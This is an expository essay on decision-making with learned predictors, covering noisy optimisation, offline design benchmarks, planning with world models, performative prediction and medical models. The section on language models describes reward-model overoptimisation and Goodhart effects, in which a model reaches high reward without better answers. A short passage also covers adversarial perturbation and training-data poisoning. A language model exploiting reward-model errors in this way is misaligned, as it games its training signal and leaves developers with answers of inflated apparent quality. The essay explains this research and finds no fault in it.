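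In general, if the errors in a problem with n variables are larger than n^(−1/2) by any fixed power of n, no algorithm can guarantee regret below 1/2 − o(1) without exponentially many look-ups. As with learning from samples, setting every variable to 1/2 does about as well without using any predictions. Singer and Vondrák cite an algorithm by Belloni and colleagues that works with polynomially many look-ups if the errors are of order 1/n. For 10,000 variables, 1/n is 0.0001 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01.

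The constant 1/2 in the formula is essential if errors are percentages. Without it, the planner can set one variable to 1 and the rest to 0, and read off that variable's contribution to within b. With the constant, setting one variable to 1 changes the value only from 0.5 to 0.5001 or 0.4999, and even an error of 0.1% hides the difference. The shared audience of 2,000 has the same effect in the example with the hidden group.

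### Random errors are easier to remove

The errors in these proofs all work against the planner. But random errors partly cancel, and how easily a planner can exploit this depends on whether the errors change from one look-up to the next.

When the predicted value comes from a simulation, such as a simulated spread of messages through a network, each run has a new random error, so the planner can reduce the error by averaging repeated runs. Reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many runs, which is straightforward but can require a lot of computation. A trained predictor usually returns the same number every time for the same input, so averaging repeated predictions doesn't reduce its error.

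Hassidim and Singer study this harder case, where each set has an independent random error that stays the same when the planner looks it up again. The plain greedy algorithm can still fail, because in each round it favours candidates whose predictions are too high by chance. They address this by averaging predictions over related sets. The planner sets aside, say, 10 people and combines the current group and a candidate with each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the 10. The candidate's score is the average prediction for these combinations. If the errors are similar in size, averaging reduces them by a factor of about 32. The 10 people take up places in the final group, but this lowers the group's value only slightly if the group is large.

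Hassidim and Singer use this idea, along with other ways of averaging for small groups, to get arbitrarily close to the error-free guarantee of 63% for any group of at least three people. The errors can be large, as long as extreme ones are rare enough. *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise* (Bhawalkar and Cai, 2025) extends the guarantee to matroid constraints, which include rules such as "at most two people from each district". An earlier algorithm for these constraints guaranteed only half as much.

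These positive results are also asymptotic. To come within 10 percentage points of the 63%, Hassidim and Singer's analysis for large groups requires picking at least 316,800 × log log n of n people. With natural logarithms, that is over 800,000 out of a million. The method may well work for much smaller groups, but this proof doesn't show that it does.

The errors of a learned predictor are probably neither independent nor adversarial. A model that overrates Anna will overrate most groups that include her. Hassidim and Singer's method for large groups can handle related errors in groups that differ by up to about √k people, but it requires independent errors in groups that differ by more. Two groups that share only Anna differ by far more than √k people, but the model may still overrate both.

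However, such errors can be harmless to the search. If the predictor overstates Anna's audience but still computes each group's value as a coverage function, the predictions keep their diminishing returns. The greedy algorithm then finds a group with at least 63% of the highest predicted value, and the guarantee for its true value is only reduced to 63% times r. For any number of picks, the group has at least 62% of the highest true value if the error is 1%, and at least 52% if the error is 10%. This is a good reason to choose a type of model with the same structure as the objective, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did when they trained a coverage function on Twitter data.

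### Accuracy only where the algorithm looks

An algorithm does not use most of the predictions it could look up. To pick 10 people from 10,000, the greedy algorithm evaluates just under 100,000 groups, out of more than 10³³ possible groups of ten. Qian and colleagues therefore propose a weaker requirement than accuracy on every option, called algorithm-dependent learnability. A class of objectives meets this requirement for a given algorithm if, with high probability, a predictor trained on polynomially many samples is accurate on every option the algorithm evaluates when run on that predictor.

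This is enough to give the greedy algorithm the guarantees in the table above. At each step, the proof uses only the predictions for the current group plus one candidate, and the algorithm evaluates all of them. Errors in other predictions can't affect its choices.

Algorithms differ in how accurate the predictions they visit must be. Qian and colleagues also analyse local search, which adds or removes one element at a time and can handle objectives where an extra element may reduce the value. It guarantees about a third of the best value when there are no errors, but errors of 1% on the visited sets reduce the guarantee to about 14% for 100 elements and 0.2% for 10,000. Gradient descent on a convex function needs accurate predicted slopes, because a prediction can be close to the true value and still slope the wrong way. If every slope the algorithm uses is within ζ of the truth, the regret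 is at most ζ times the width of the search region, plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps. With 10,000 variables between 0 and 1, the width is 100, so a slope error of 0.001 can contribute up to 0.1 to the regret.

The requirement is hard to check in advance because the predictor affects which options the algorithm visits. If the predictor overrates Anna, the greedy algorithm may pick her first and then evaluate thousands of groups that include her, few of which may be in the records. After the run, the planner knows which groups the algorithm visited and could test some of them if new trials are possible. But retraining the predictor on the results may lead the algorithm to visit different groups, whose predictions would also need checking.

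The theorem also doesn't establish which objectives meet the requirement. For coverage functions in general, none of the usual ways of collecting samples can guarantee a predictor that meets it. A predictor accurate enough along the greedy path to guarantee a fixed share of the best value would contradict the impossibility theorem of Balkanski and colleagues. The requirement isn't necessary for a good decision, since a predictor that overstates every group's value by 50% violates it without changing any of the greedy algorithm's choices.

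Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's path is unavailable in practice. Their method instead pieces together plausible paths from recorded options and trains a model on those. They call the link between this method and their theorems "motivational rather than a formal implication", so the theorems don't guarantee that the method will make good choices.

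## Optimisers that search beyond the data

A search algorithm needs accurate predictions for the options it evaluates. Accurate predictions are hardest to get when the algorithm can generate new options, as in wing or molecule design, because the designs predicted to perform best are often unlike any in the training data.

### How a search leaves the data

Suppose a farmer has spread zero, one, two, three and four bags of fertiliser on five similar fields and harvested 0, 9, 16, 21 and 24 extra sacks of grain. The straight line that best fits these results predicts 2 extra sacks plus 6 for each bag. It is never off by more than 2 sacks on the recorded amounts. If the optimiser has to choose one of those amounts, it picks four bags, which the line predicts will add 26 sacks and which actually add 24. If it can choose any amount up to ten bags, it picks ten, because the line keeps rising and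 predicts 62 sacks there. But too much fertiliser harms the crop, and the true gain from b bags is b × (10 − b) sacks. Ten bags add nothing, while the best choice, five bags, would have added 25.

A curve would have fitted the farmer's data better than a line, but flexible models such as neural networks can go wrong in a similar way.

1. The search starts from a good recorded design and changes it in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest.
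2. Near the records, training has pulled the predictions towards measured values. Further away there are no measurements to correct them, so they depend on the form of the model and on accidents of its training.
3. Where the predictions are too low, the search turns back. Where they are too high, it carries on, so it tends to end at a design that the model badly overestimates.

Designs with many variables make this worse. Suppose a design has 60 variables but only one affects its value, and increasing that variable by 1 raises the value by 1. If the predicted slope for each variable has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a step in the direction of steepest predicted increase has a predicted gain of about 4 per unit of distance. The true gain is about 0.25, because most of the step changes variables that don't affect the value. If the design had only the one useful variable,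 the predicted and true gains would both be about 1.

Keeping the search close to the recorded designs would avoid these errors, but it would also rule out most improvements. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Design-Bench* that a design better than every recorded one usually has to differ from them at least somewhat. Searching beyond the data can work well when the objective is a sum of separate contributions from each part of the design, because a model can learn the best version of each part from different records and combine them in a design that nobody has tried.

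### A longer list and a wider search

Choosing from a fixed list is safer than searching beyond the data, even when the predictions are poor. Suppose an optimiser picks the candidate with the highest predicted score from a list of 100. The candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each predicted score is the true quality plus an independent normal error.

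| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted score of the pick | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

If the prediction error has a standard deviation of 1, the predicted scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. The weight w in the shrinkage formula is then 1/2, so on average half of the winning score is quality. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, w is 1/10.

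In both cases the pick is still better than a random candidate, and a longer list would improve it. With 10,000 candidates, the true quality of the pick rises to 2.7 for an error of 1 and to 1.2 for an error of 3. The gap between the pick's predicted and true quality also grows (the optimiser's curse), but more choice doesn't make the decision worse on average as long as the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for all candidates.

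A search that goes beyond the data breaks the second condition. Suppose that 100 of the candidates resemble the records and have an error of 1, while another 100 are unfamiliar and have an error of 3. The optimiser will nearly always choose the unfamiliar candidate with the highest predicted score, because that score is about 7.9, compared with 3.5 for the best-looking familiar candidate. Adding the unfamiliar candidates therefore lowers the true quality of the choice from 1.8 to about 0.8, even though they are on average as good as the others.

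### Designing robots, materials and wings

Design-Bench is a set of test problems for this kind of search. Each problem provides a fixed collection of designs with their values, and an algorithm must propose better designs without testing any. In the Ant problem, a design consists of 60 numbers for the size, orientation and position of a four-legged robot's limbs, and a simulator measures how fast the robot runs. In other problems, the goal is a short DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein, or a material that remains superconducting at a high temperature.

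The obvious method is to train a neural network on the records and follow its slope uphill, which is called gradient ascent. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, proposed a surrogate that makes unfamiliar designs look worse. During training, the method starts from recorded designs, takes 50 uphill steps on the current surrogate and lowers the predictions at the points it reaches. To keep the surrogate from underestimating everything, it also raises the predictions for the recorded designs. The quantity that training minimises is

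α × (average prediction at the points reached − average prediction at the recorded designs) + half the mean squared error on the records.

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the optimiser starts from the best recorded design and again takes 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where training has corrected the overestimates. Under assumptions about the smoothness of the objective and the behaviour of the network, a large enough α ensures that predictions at the points the search reaches are on average no higher than the true values. This removes the average disappointment but gives no guarantee about regret. If α is too large, the search never leaves the recorded designs and finds nothing better.

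Qian and colleagues compared their own method, which learns from plausible search paths, with 24 others on five of the Design-Bench problems. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on the best one, averaged over eight runs. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst design in the full dataset, which includes designs withheld from the methods, and 1 to the best.

| Problem | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative surrogate | Path-based method |
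|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.674 |

Plain gradient ascent did much worse on the Ant robot than keeping the best recorded design. Training several networks and running gradient ascent on the lowest of their predictions barely helped, with a score of 0.282. Plain ascent also did slightly worse than the best recorded design on the D'Kitty robot, but on the superconductor and the two DNA problems it beat the best recorded design and did at least as well as the conservative surrogate. The shorter DNA sequences leave little room for unfamiliar designs, since the records contain about half of all possible sequences.

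The conservative surrogate therefore protects against disasters more than it improves the typical result. Its average rank among the 25 methods was 10.3, compared with 12.0 for plain ascent. Results also depend on the search algorithm. An evolutionary algorithm running on an ordinary surrogate had the highest average score on the Ant robot, 1.712, but its results varied greatly between runs. On the D'Kitty robot it scored 0.725, well below the best recorded design.

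The scoring is generous to every method. If only one proposal in 20 were good, a batch of 128 would still contain a good one 99.9% of the time, but someone who could build only one design would usually not get a good one. The superconductor scores are also uncertain because nobody made the materials. A second learned model, trained on more data, supplies the "true" values, so a high score may partly reflect that model's overestimates.

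*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a more trustworthy airflow simulation to check the wing designs that a learned surrogate rates highest. It describes each wing by 38 numbers and aims for a high ratio of lift to drag. The surrogate estimates this ratio in about a second, while the simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. In one experiment, the optimiser used 4,096 surrogate predictions in its search and then simulated the 32 wings with the highest predictions. It did this ten times for each of three loads on the wing. The simulation returned a valid result for 0% of the wings at low load, 26% at medium load and 37% at high load.

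Many of these failures happened while the software was building the grid of points that the simulation needs, so they don't prove that the wings were bad. Yang and colleagues retried 1,913 of the failed shapes with a finer grid, and 605 worked. Even so, the standard procedure was far less reliable on the shapes that the surrogate scored highly than on recorded wings. It worked for 999 of 1,000 recorded wings, though these were chosen from wings that had succeeded before. The surrogate was trained only on successful simulations, so it had not been trained to give low scores to shapes that would fail.

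The recommended wings that returned valid results performed very well. At medium load, their average ratio was 33.2, slightly above the 33.0 of a method that used each simulation to redirect its search. But only four of ten runs recommended a working wing, compared with all ten for the method that redirected its search. Using the simulation results only to reorder an existing shortlist hardly helped, because most of the shortlisted wings had the same problems.

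Failures were hard to predict for the same reason that lift was. Yang and colleagues trained models on the recorded wings to recognise designs that would fail. Given one failing and one working design from the records, these models gave the failing one the higher risk 65% to 71% of the time. On the optimisers' proposals at low load, they did so 41% to 52% of the time, which is about as often as guessing would.

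Even when the simulation works, a wing with a higher predicted ratio can perform worse. In one run at low load, an AI agent's first wing had a predicted ratio of 20.6, but the simulation failed. The agent then tried a less extreme shape, which had a predicted ratio of 18.3 and a simulated ratio of 16.0. The next wing had a higher predicted ratio, 19.1, but its simulated ratio was only 15.7.

### Language models and their reward models

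Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to give helpful answers. People can't judge every answer during training, so the developers ask them to compare a limited number of answers in pairs. The developers then train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and train the language model to write answers that this model scores highly. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method in which the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

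Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied both methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose to a peak and then fell.

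The experiment measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original language model. For best-of-n sampling it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for 100 answers. If d is the square root of this divergence, the improvement in the large model's score was close to

d × (α − β × d)

for best-of-n sampling, with α and β depending on the small reward model. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. For a reward model whose best results came at 100 answers, the formula puts the return to the starting quality at about five million answers. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with a logarithm in the second term. Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. Because the judge was itself a model, the results show how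 two models come apart and are only indirect evidence about human judgements.

A very small number of bad predictions can produce such a peak. Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model predicts it exactly for 999 in every 1,000 answers. The remaining answer is of average quality, but the model gives it a score of 10, perhaps because it contains a phrase the model has wrongly learned to score highly.

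| Number of answers | Average score of the pick | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A sample of 100 answers contains an overrated one about 10% of the time. A sample of 10,000 almost always contains one, and the system returns it. The reward model's mean absolute error is only about 0.01 in both cases.

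Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) derive a general limit on the reward model's error in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* Best-of-n sampling makes any particular answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most n times that on ordinary answers, and the typical error can grow by a factor of up to √n. If the typical error is 0.1 on ordinary answers, it can be at most 1 on the chosen answers when n is 100, and at most 10 when n is 10,000. Their limit on regret has two parts. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a very good answer, and the other grows with √n, so there is a best number of answers. That number depends on the accuracy of the reward model and on how often the language model writes good answers.

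### When extreme errors are common

In the example with normally distributed errors, quality kept improving as the list of candidates grew. This changes when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, the likeliest explanation for a score of 10 is that quality and error are both about 5, because two values of 5 are much more probable than a single value of 10. Now suppose the error follows a Cauchy distribution, which is heavy-tailed, with density proportional to 1/(1 + t²) for an error of t. An error near 10 is then not especially rare, but a quality of 5 still is, so the answer's expected quality is only about 0.2. For a score of 100 it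 is about 0.02, so the most extreme scores are almost useless for judging quality. An optimiser that searches long enough will end up with an answer that is, on average, no better than a random one.

When developers train a language model to maximise a reward, they commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence so that the model stays close to its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence and no real improvement in its answers.

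Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that is wrongly scored at a million. Training that raises this chance to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 to the average reward. The divergence is about 0.006, far below the 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 answers, because 99.9% of the model's behaviour is unchanged. The penalty is therefore tiny compared with the reward, and the other answers haven't improved.

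Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit, provided that the original model has some chance of writing answers of any quality, however high. They searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the errors consistent with light tails. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore more a danger for future reward signals than a known defect of those models. But light tails alone don't guarantee safety. In the example with one overrated answer in 1,000, no error is larger than about 10 points plus an ordinary variation in quality, yet the gain still disappears because the errors depend on the kind of answer.

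### Planning inside a learned model

Robots and other machines can plan several steps ahead using a learned world model, which predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the model, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the sequence with the best score.

To predict further ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point of the next. If every step adds a new error of 0.01 and enlarges the existing error by 10%, the error after 20 steps is

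0.01 × (1.1²⁰ − 1) / 0.1,

or about 0.57. Without the enlargement it would be 0.20. In a system that damps existing errors by 10% a step, it would never exceed 0.10. A model with a given one-step error may therefore be adequate for one machine and useless for another. Planners often observe the real state again after a few steps and make a new plan, which stops old errors from accumulating but doesn't undo the actions already taken.

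The planner may also compare hundreds of sequences, and it is more likely to choose one if these errors happen to make its outcome look good. As with routes, errors in the sequences' scores can change the choice only if they differ from one sequence to another, and the average prediction error may be low even when they do.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tested how much this matters. They used four kinds of world model on four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place and moving a jointed arm. For each task, they took 256 starting positions and 300 possible action sequences per position, and ran every sequence in the simulator to see its real outcome. This let them split each model's squared error exactly into a part common to all 300 sequences and a part that differed between them.

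The common part of the error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The experimenters used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the differences between sequences gave a better ranking and a better top 30 than correcting the common part, even though it left more squared error. Correcting the common part was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16 combinations.

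An error common to all the predicted outcomes can still affect the planner's choice. Suppose two actions would move a block to positions 10 and 12, and the goal is position 12. If the model predicts 15 and 17, the planner chooses the first action, because 15 is nearer to 12. The models in the study also score outcomes by their distance from a goal. In a separate experiment with a fifth model, Min and colleagues carried out the average of the 30 top-ranked sequences, and correcting the common error led to better results on two tasks. Which correction is more useful seems to depend on the setting. A working planner can't make either correction, because both require knowing the real outcomes in advance.

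The study also measured how well the fifth model's scores agreed with real success. For the block-pushing task, the rank correlation between predicted scores and real outcomes was 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. When the model scored the real outcomes instead of its own predictions, the correlation rose to 0.63, so much of the ordering had been lost in prediction. On a cube-moving task, the correlation was close to zero in both cases, so the distance measure itself was uninformative and better predictions wouldn't have helped the planner.

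In an older test with this model, the experimenters removed a part of the training that keeps the model's internal descriptions of different situations distinct. The prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but the planner succeeded less often on every task. When a model describes all situations almost identically, its next description is easy to predict but useless for choosing an action.

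Min and colleagues tested whether planning improves when the model is trained to predict the differences between actions more accurately. They compared six training methods on all four tasks, with three runs each. One method reduced the error in these differences by 8% on the jointed-arm task, but the planner's success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8.1 to +3.5. None of the methods tested in full planning produced a confirmed improvement over ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

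A model can lower its squared error by understating the effects of actions when those effects are uncertain. If an action is equally likely to push a block left or right, predicting that the block will stay put gives the smallest squared error, but it makes different actions look alike. Early results suggested, surprisingly, that training methods that discourage this understatement produce larger errors in the predicted differences but better choices. The team then ran a replication, with its expected results fixed in advance, on 2,048 new starting positions for the block-pushing task, with four action sequences for each.

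| Predicted for methods that discourage understatement | After 5 model steps | After 20 model steps |
|---|---|---|
| Larger error in the differences | Opposite result | Confirmed |
| Lower regret | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Regret was lower at both lengths, but the difference could have been due to chance. After 20 steps the estimated difference was −0.064, with a range from −0.127 to +0.001, so a real benefit is plausible. So the evidence that the largest part of the prediction error can matter less for choosing actions is stronger than the evidence that anyone knows how to use this to train a better planner.

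### Errors chosen by an attacker

An attacker can deliberately search for the model errors that an optimiser finds by accident. Small changes to many inputs can add up. If a score is the sum of 10,000 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, an attacker who shifts each input by 0.01 in the right direction changes the score by 10, while random shifts of the same size typically change it by about 0.1. An attacker who can add false records to the training data can instead inflate the prediction for a chosen option, most easily one with few genuine records. Harvard Magazine's *AI and adversarial attacks* reports a medical example in which a model correctly classified an image as benign, then classified it as malignant with 100% confidence after carefully designed noise, invisible to the human eye, was added. The example doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in hospitals. Yaron Singer, who worked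 on this problem, suggested using several classifiers so that an attacker can't know which one is making the decision.

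## Predictions that stop holding once the decision acts on them

In the examples so far, the true value of an option stayed the same whether or not anyone predicted it. Many decisions, however, change the outcome that was predicted. A doctor who expects a patient to do badly may change the treatment, and an app that recommends an empty road fills it with traffic. A predictor learns from what happened under past practice. Once the optimiser replaces that practice, even a predictor that made no errors on the old cases can be wrong about the new ones.

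### Low risk because of the treatment

The best-known case comes from research on pneumonia. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, describe a hospital algorithm that learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. The pattern was real. Hospitals were more likely to put these patients in intensive care, and the better care lowered their risk. (Wang and colleagues give the predicted outcome as readmission, but accounts of the case usually trace it to a 1997 study of pneumonia deaths by Cooper and colleagues.)

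Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die in intensive care and 20% would die on an ordinary ward, while 10% of patients without asthma die on the ward. If a hospital has always sent patients with asthma to intensive care, its records contain death rates of 5% for them and 10% for the others, and a perfect predictor reproduces those rates. An optimiser that reserves intensive care for the patients with the highest predicted risk then moves patients with asthma to the ward, where their death rate rises to 20% because the predicted 5% held only while they received intensive care.

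More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of them shows what happens to a patient with asthma on the ward.

### Conditioning on an action and taking it

Let T be the treatment, with 1 for intensive care and 0 for the ward, and let Y be 1 if the patient dies. Y with a subscript, as in Y₁ or Y₀, is the outcome the patient would have if someone set the treatment to that value. P(Y = 1 | T = 1) is then the death rate among patients who received intensive care, and P(Y₁ = 1) is the death rate if everybody received it. Statisticians call the first conditioning on an action and the second intervening. The two rates differ when the reasons for choosing a treatment are also related to the outcome, as in these invented records:

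| Patients | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| All | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) |

Intensive care halves the risk of death for both kinds of patient, but its overall death rate is more than twice the ward's because it receives most of the severe cases. If all 2,000 patients went to intensive care, 11% would die, compared with 22% if they all stayed on the ward.

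If X stands for what the records contain about a patient, here the severity, the effect of taking an action is

P(Y_t = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | T = t, X = x) × P(X = x),

where the sum runs over all values x. Conditioning on the action replaces P(X = x) with P(X = x | T = t), the mix of patients who happened to receive that treatment.

The formula works only if X includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Real records often omit some of these influences, because doctors notice things they don't write down. The formula also requires that some patients of every kind received each treatment, but in the asthma example no patients with asthma were treated on the ward.

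### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions need only a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, whose argument Wang and colleagues summarise, call them "prediction policy problems" and illustrate them with an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the chance of rain, so a forecast is enough to decide. If getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying the umbrella, it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A farmer deciding whether to pay for cloud seeding can't use the same forecast, because the farmer needs to know how much more likely rain is with seeding than without it.

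Many real decisions resemble the farmer's. A college that can tutor only one student might choose the one most likely to drop out. Suppose the first student has a 60% risk of dropping out because the family is about to move, and tutoring would lower it to 59%. The second has a 40% risk because of poor marks, and tutoring would lower it to 20%. The predicted risks are exactly right, but a college that ranks students by risk would tutor the first, even though tutoring would help the second much more.

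Kleinberg and co-authors' main example is hip and knee replacement. They used data from Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, to predict which recipients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, too soon to benefit much from it. They estimated that operating on lower-risk patients instead of the riskiest tenth would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

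Wang and colleagues object that this gets nearly four out of five decisions wrong. That overstates the harm, because the number of operations stays the same and each postponed operation goes to somebody else who needs one. Their stronger objection is that the calculation assumes everyone with the same risk of death would gain equally from surgery, although patients differ in their pain, complications and speed of recovery. Predicting death identifies some patients who will gain little, but it doesn't rank the rest by how much they would gain.

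The two sides disagree most about how common such problems are. Kleinberg and co-authors hold that they are common and important, while Wang and colleagues found none where the best intervention could be identified without a causal model. But Wang and colleagues looked at decisions about individual people, and they place Google Maps outside the category they criticise. A single driver's choice of route is close to an umbrella problem because one car barely affects the traffic, but a service that directs thousands of cars may change the traffic it predicts.

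### A forecast that changes the traffic

Suppose 1,000 cars drive into a town every morning. Road A takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, and road B always takes 30 minutes. When 200 cars use A, the drive takes 24 minutes, and the predictor correctly learns to predict that time. If an app then sends all 1,000 cars to A, the drive takes 40 minutes, which is 16 minutes longer than predicted and 10 minutes longer than on B.

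In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalized such effects in general terms. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They replace the fixed distribution D of ordinary learning theory with D(θ), the distribution that results from using a predictor with parameters θ. A predictor's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ).

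The usual response to changed data is to retrain the model, but this can fail in the two-road example. After the jam, the retrained app predicts 40 minutes for A and sends everyone to B. A is then empty and would take 20 minutes, so the next update sends everyone back to A.

A published prediction can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. If the outcome changes continuously with the prediction and both stay within the same range, at least one prediction must equal the outcome it causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace this argument to papers that Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon published in 1954. The argument doesn't apply to the app that moves all the cars at once, because the outcome there doesn't change continuously with the prediction.

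Suppose instead that drivers respond gradually. When the predicted time for A is 30 minutes, 500 cars take it, and each minute less in the prediction attracts 25 more cars. A prediction of ŷ minutes then leads to an actual time of 45 − ŷ/2 minutes. If the first prediction is 24 minutes, daily retraining gives predictions of 33, 28.5, 30.75 and so on, approaching 30. If each minute less attracted 50 more cars, the actual time would be 60 − ŷ, and the predictions would alternate between 24 and 36 indefinitely.

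Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for losses that are smooth and strongly convex (curved at least as sharply as some parabola). Repeated retraining converges if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the predictor, γ how sharply the loss curves, and β how strongly its slope responds to a change in the data. For one predicted number and squared error, γ/β is 1, so the actual time must change by less than a minute for each minute of change in the prediction. It changes by half a minute in the example that settles down and by a full minute in the one that doesn't.

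### Accurate on its own data

This retraining ends with a performatively stable predictor, meaning that no other predictor would fit the resulting data better. It may still lead to poor decisions. In the traffic example, the stable prediction of 30 minutes is exactly right, with 500 cars on each road. But every driver needs 30 minutes, the same as if road A had never been built. If only 250 cars took road A, the trip on it would take 25 minutes and the average over both roads would be 28.75 minutes, the lowest possible. To achieve that, the app would have to get 750 drivers to take the other road, which would be five minutes slower.

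Perdomo and colleagues point out that a bank may charge a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default, and that the high rate then raises the risk. Suppose a group of customers defaults 8% of the time at the ordinary rate and 15% of the time at the high one, which the bank charges whenever the predicted risk is above 10%. A prediction of either 8% or 15% will come true, because it leads the bank to charge the rate that produces that level of default. A bank that starts by predicting 15% will never see evidence that its high rate is causing some of the defaults.

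Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected at such a point don't contradict the predictor but also don't show how a different one would have performed. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that stable predictors can be far from the lowest achievable performative risk. Stricter accuracy checks don't solve this problem. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases it gives a 30% chance turn out positive, and multicalibrated if this also holds within many subgroups. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can be multicalibrated on the data it produces and still have the highest possible performative risk.

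Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is strongly convex and neither it nor the data change abruptly, every stable predictor lies close to one with the lowest performative risk. How close depends on how strongly people respond.

Low performative risk doesn't guarantee a good decision either if the loss measures only prediction error and not whether the outcome is good for anyone. A predictor can reduce its error by making people more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome depends partly on the prediction. With numbers chosen for illustration, the chance of the outcome is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is then exactly right. Predicting 83% raises the chance only to 77%, so the prediction is wrong, but its mean squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead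 of 0.188) because a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict.

### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine what can happen when doctors use a predicted outcome to decide on treatment. In their leading example, a medical centre wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It keeps the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who gain little and leaves out those who would have gained most.

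Suppose the two groups are equally large. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without. When the centre stops giving radiotherapy to the second group, overall six-month survival falls from 60% to 50%.

The model now looks better on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In the example, it rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups.

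A model can appear to perform worse because doctors acted on its predictions successfully. Suppose a model correctly gives one half of the patients a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other half 10%, and doctors then give the high-risk half a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. The model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, even though the AUC fell because the treatment prevented heart attacks.

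Checking calibration after the model's introduction would reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example, because the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% now survive. But the heart model would fail the same check, because it predicts a 30% risk for a group whose risk has fallen to 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before its introduction stays calibrated afterwards only if it makes no difference to patients, because for every kind of patient either the treatment doesn't change or the change has no effect.

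These results come from theorems and simulations, not observations of patients. They assume a single yes-or-no feature and that either everybody or nobody was treated in the past. Under these assumptions, a model could be harmful while its AUC rose, even without extreme treatment effects.

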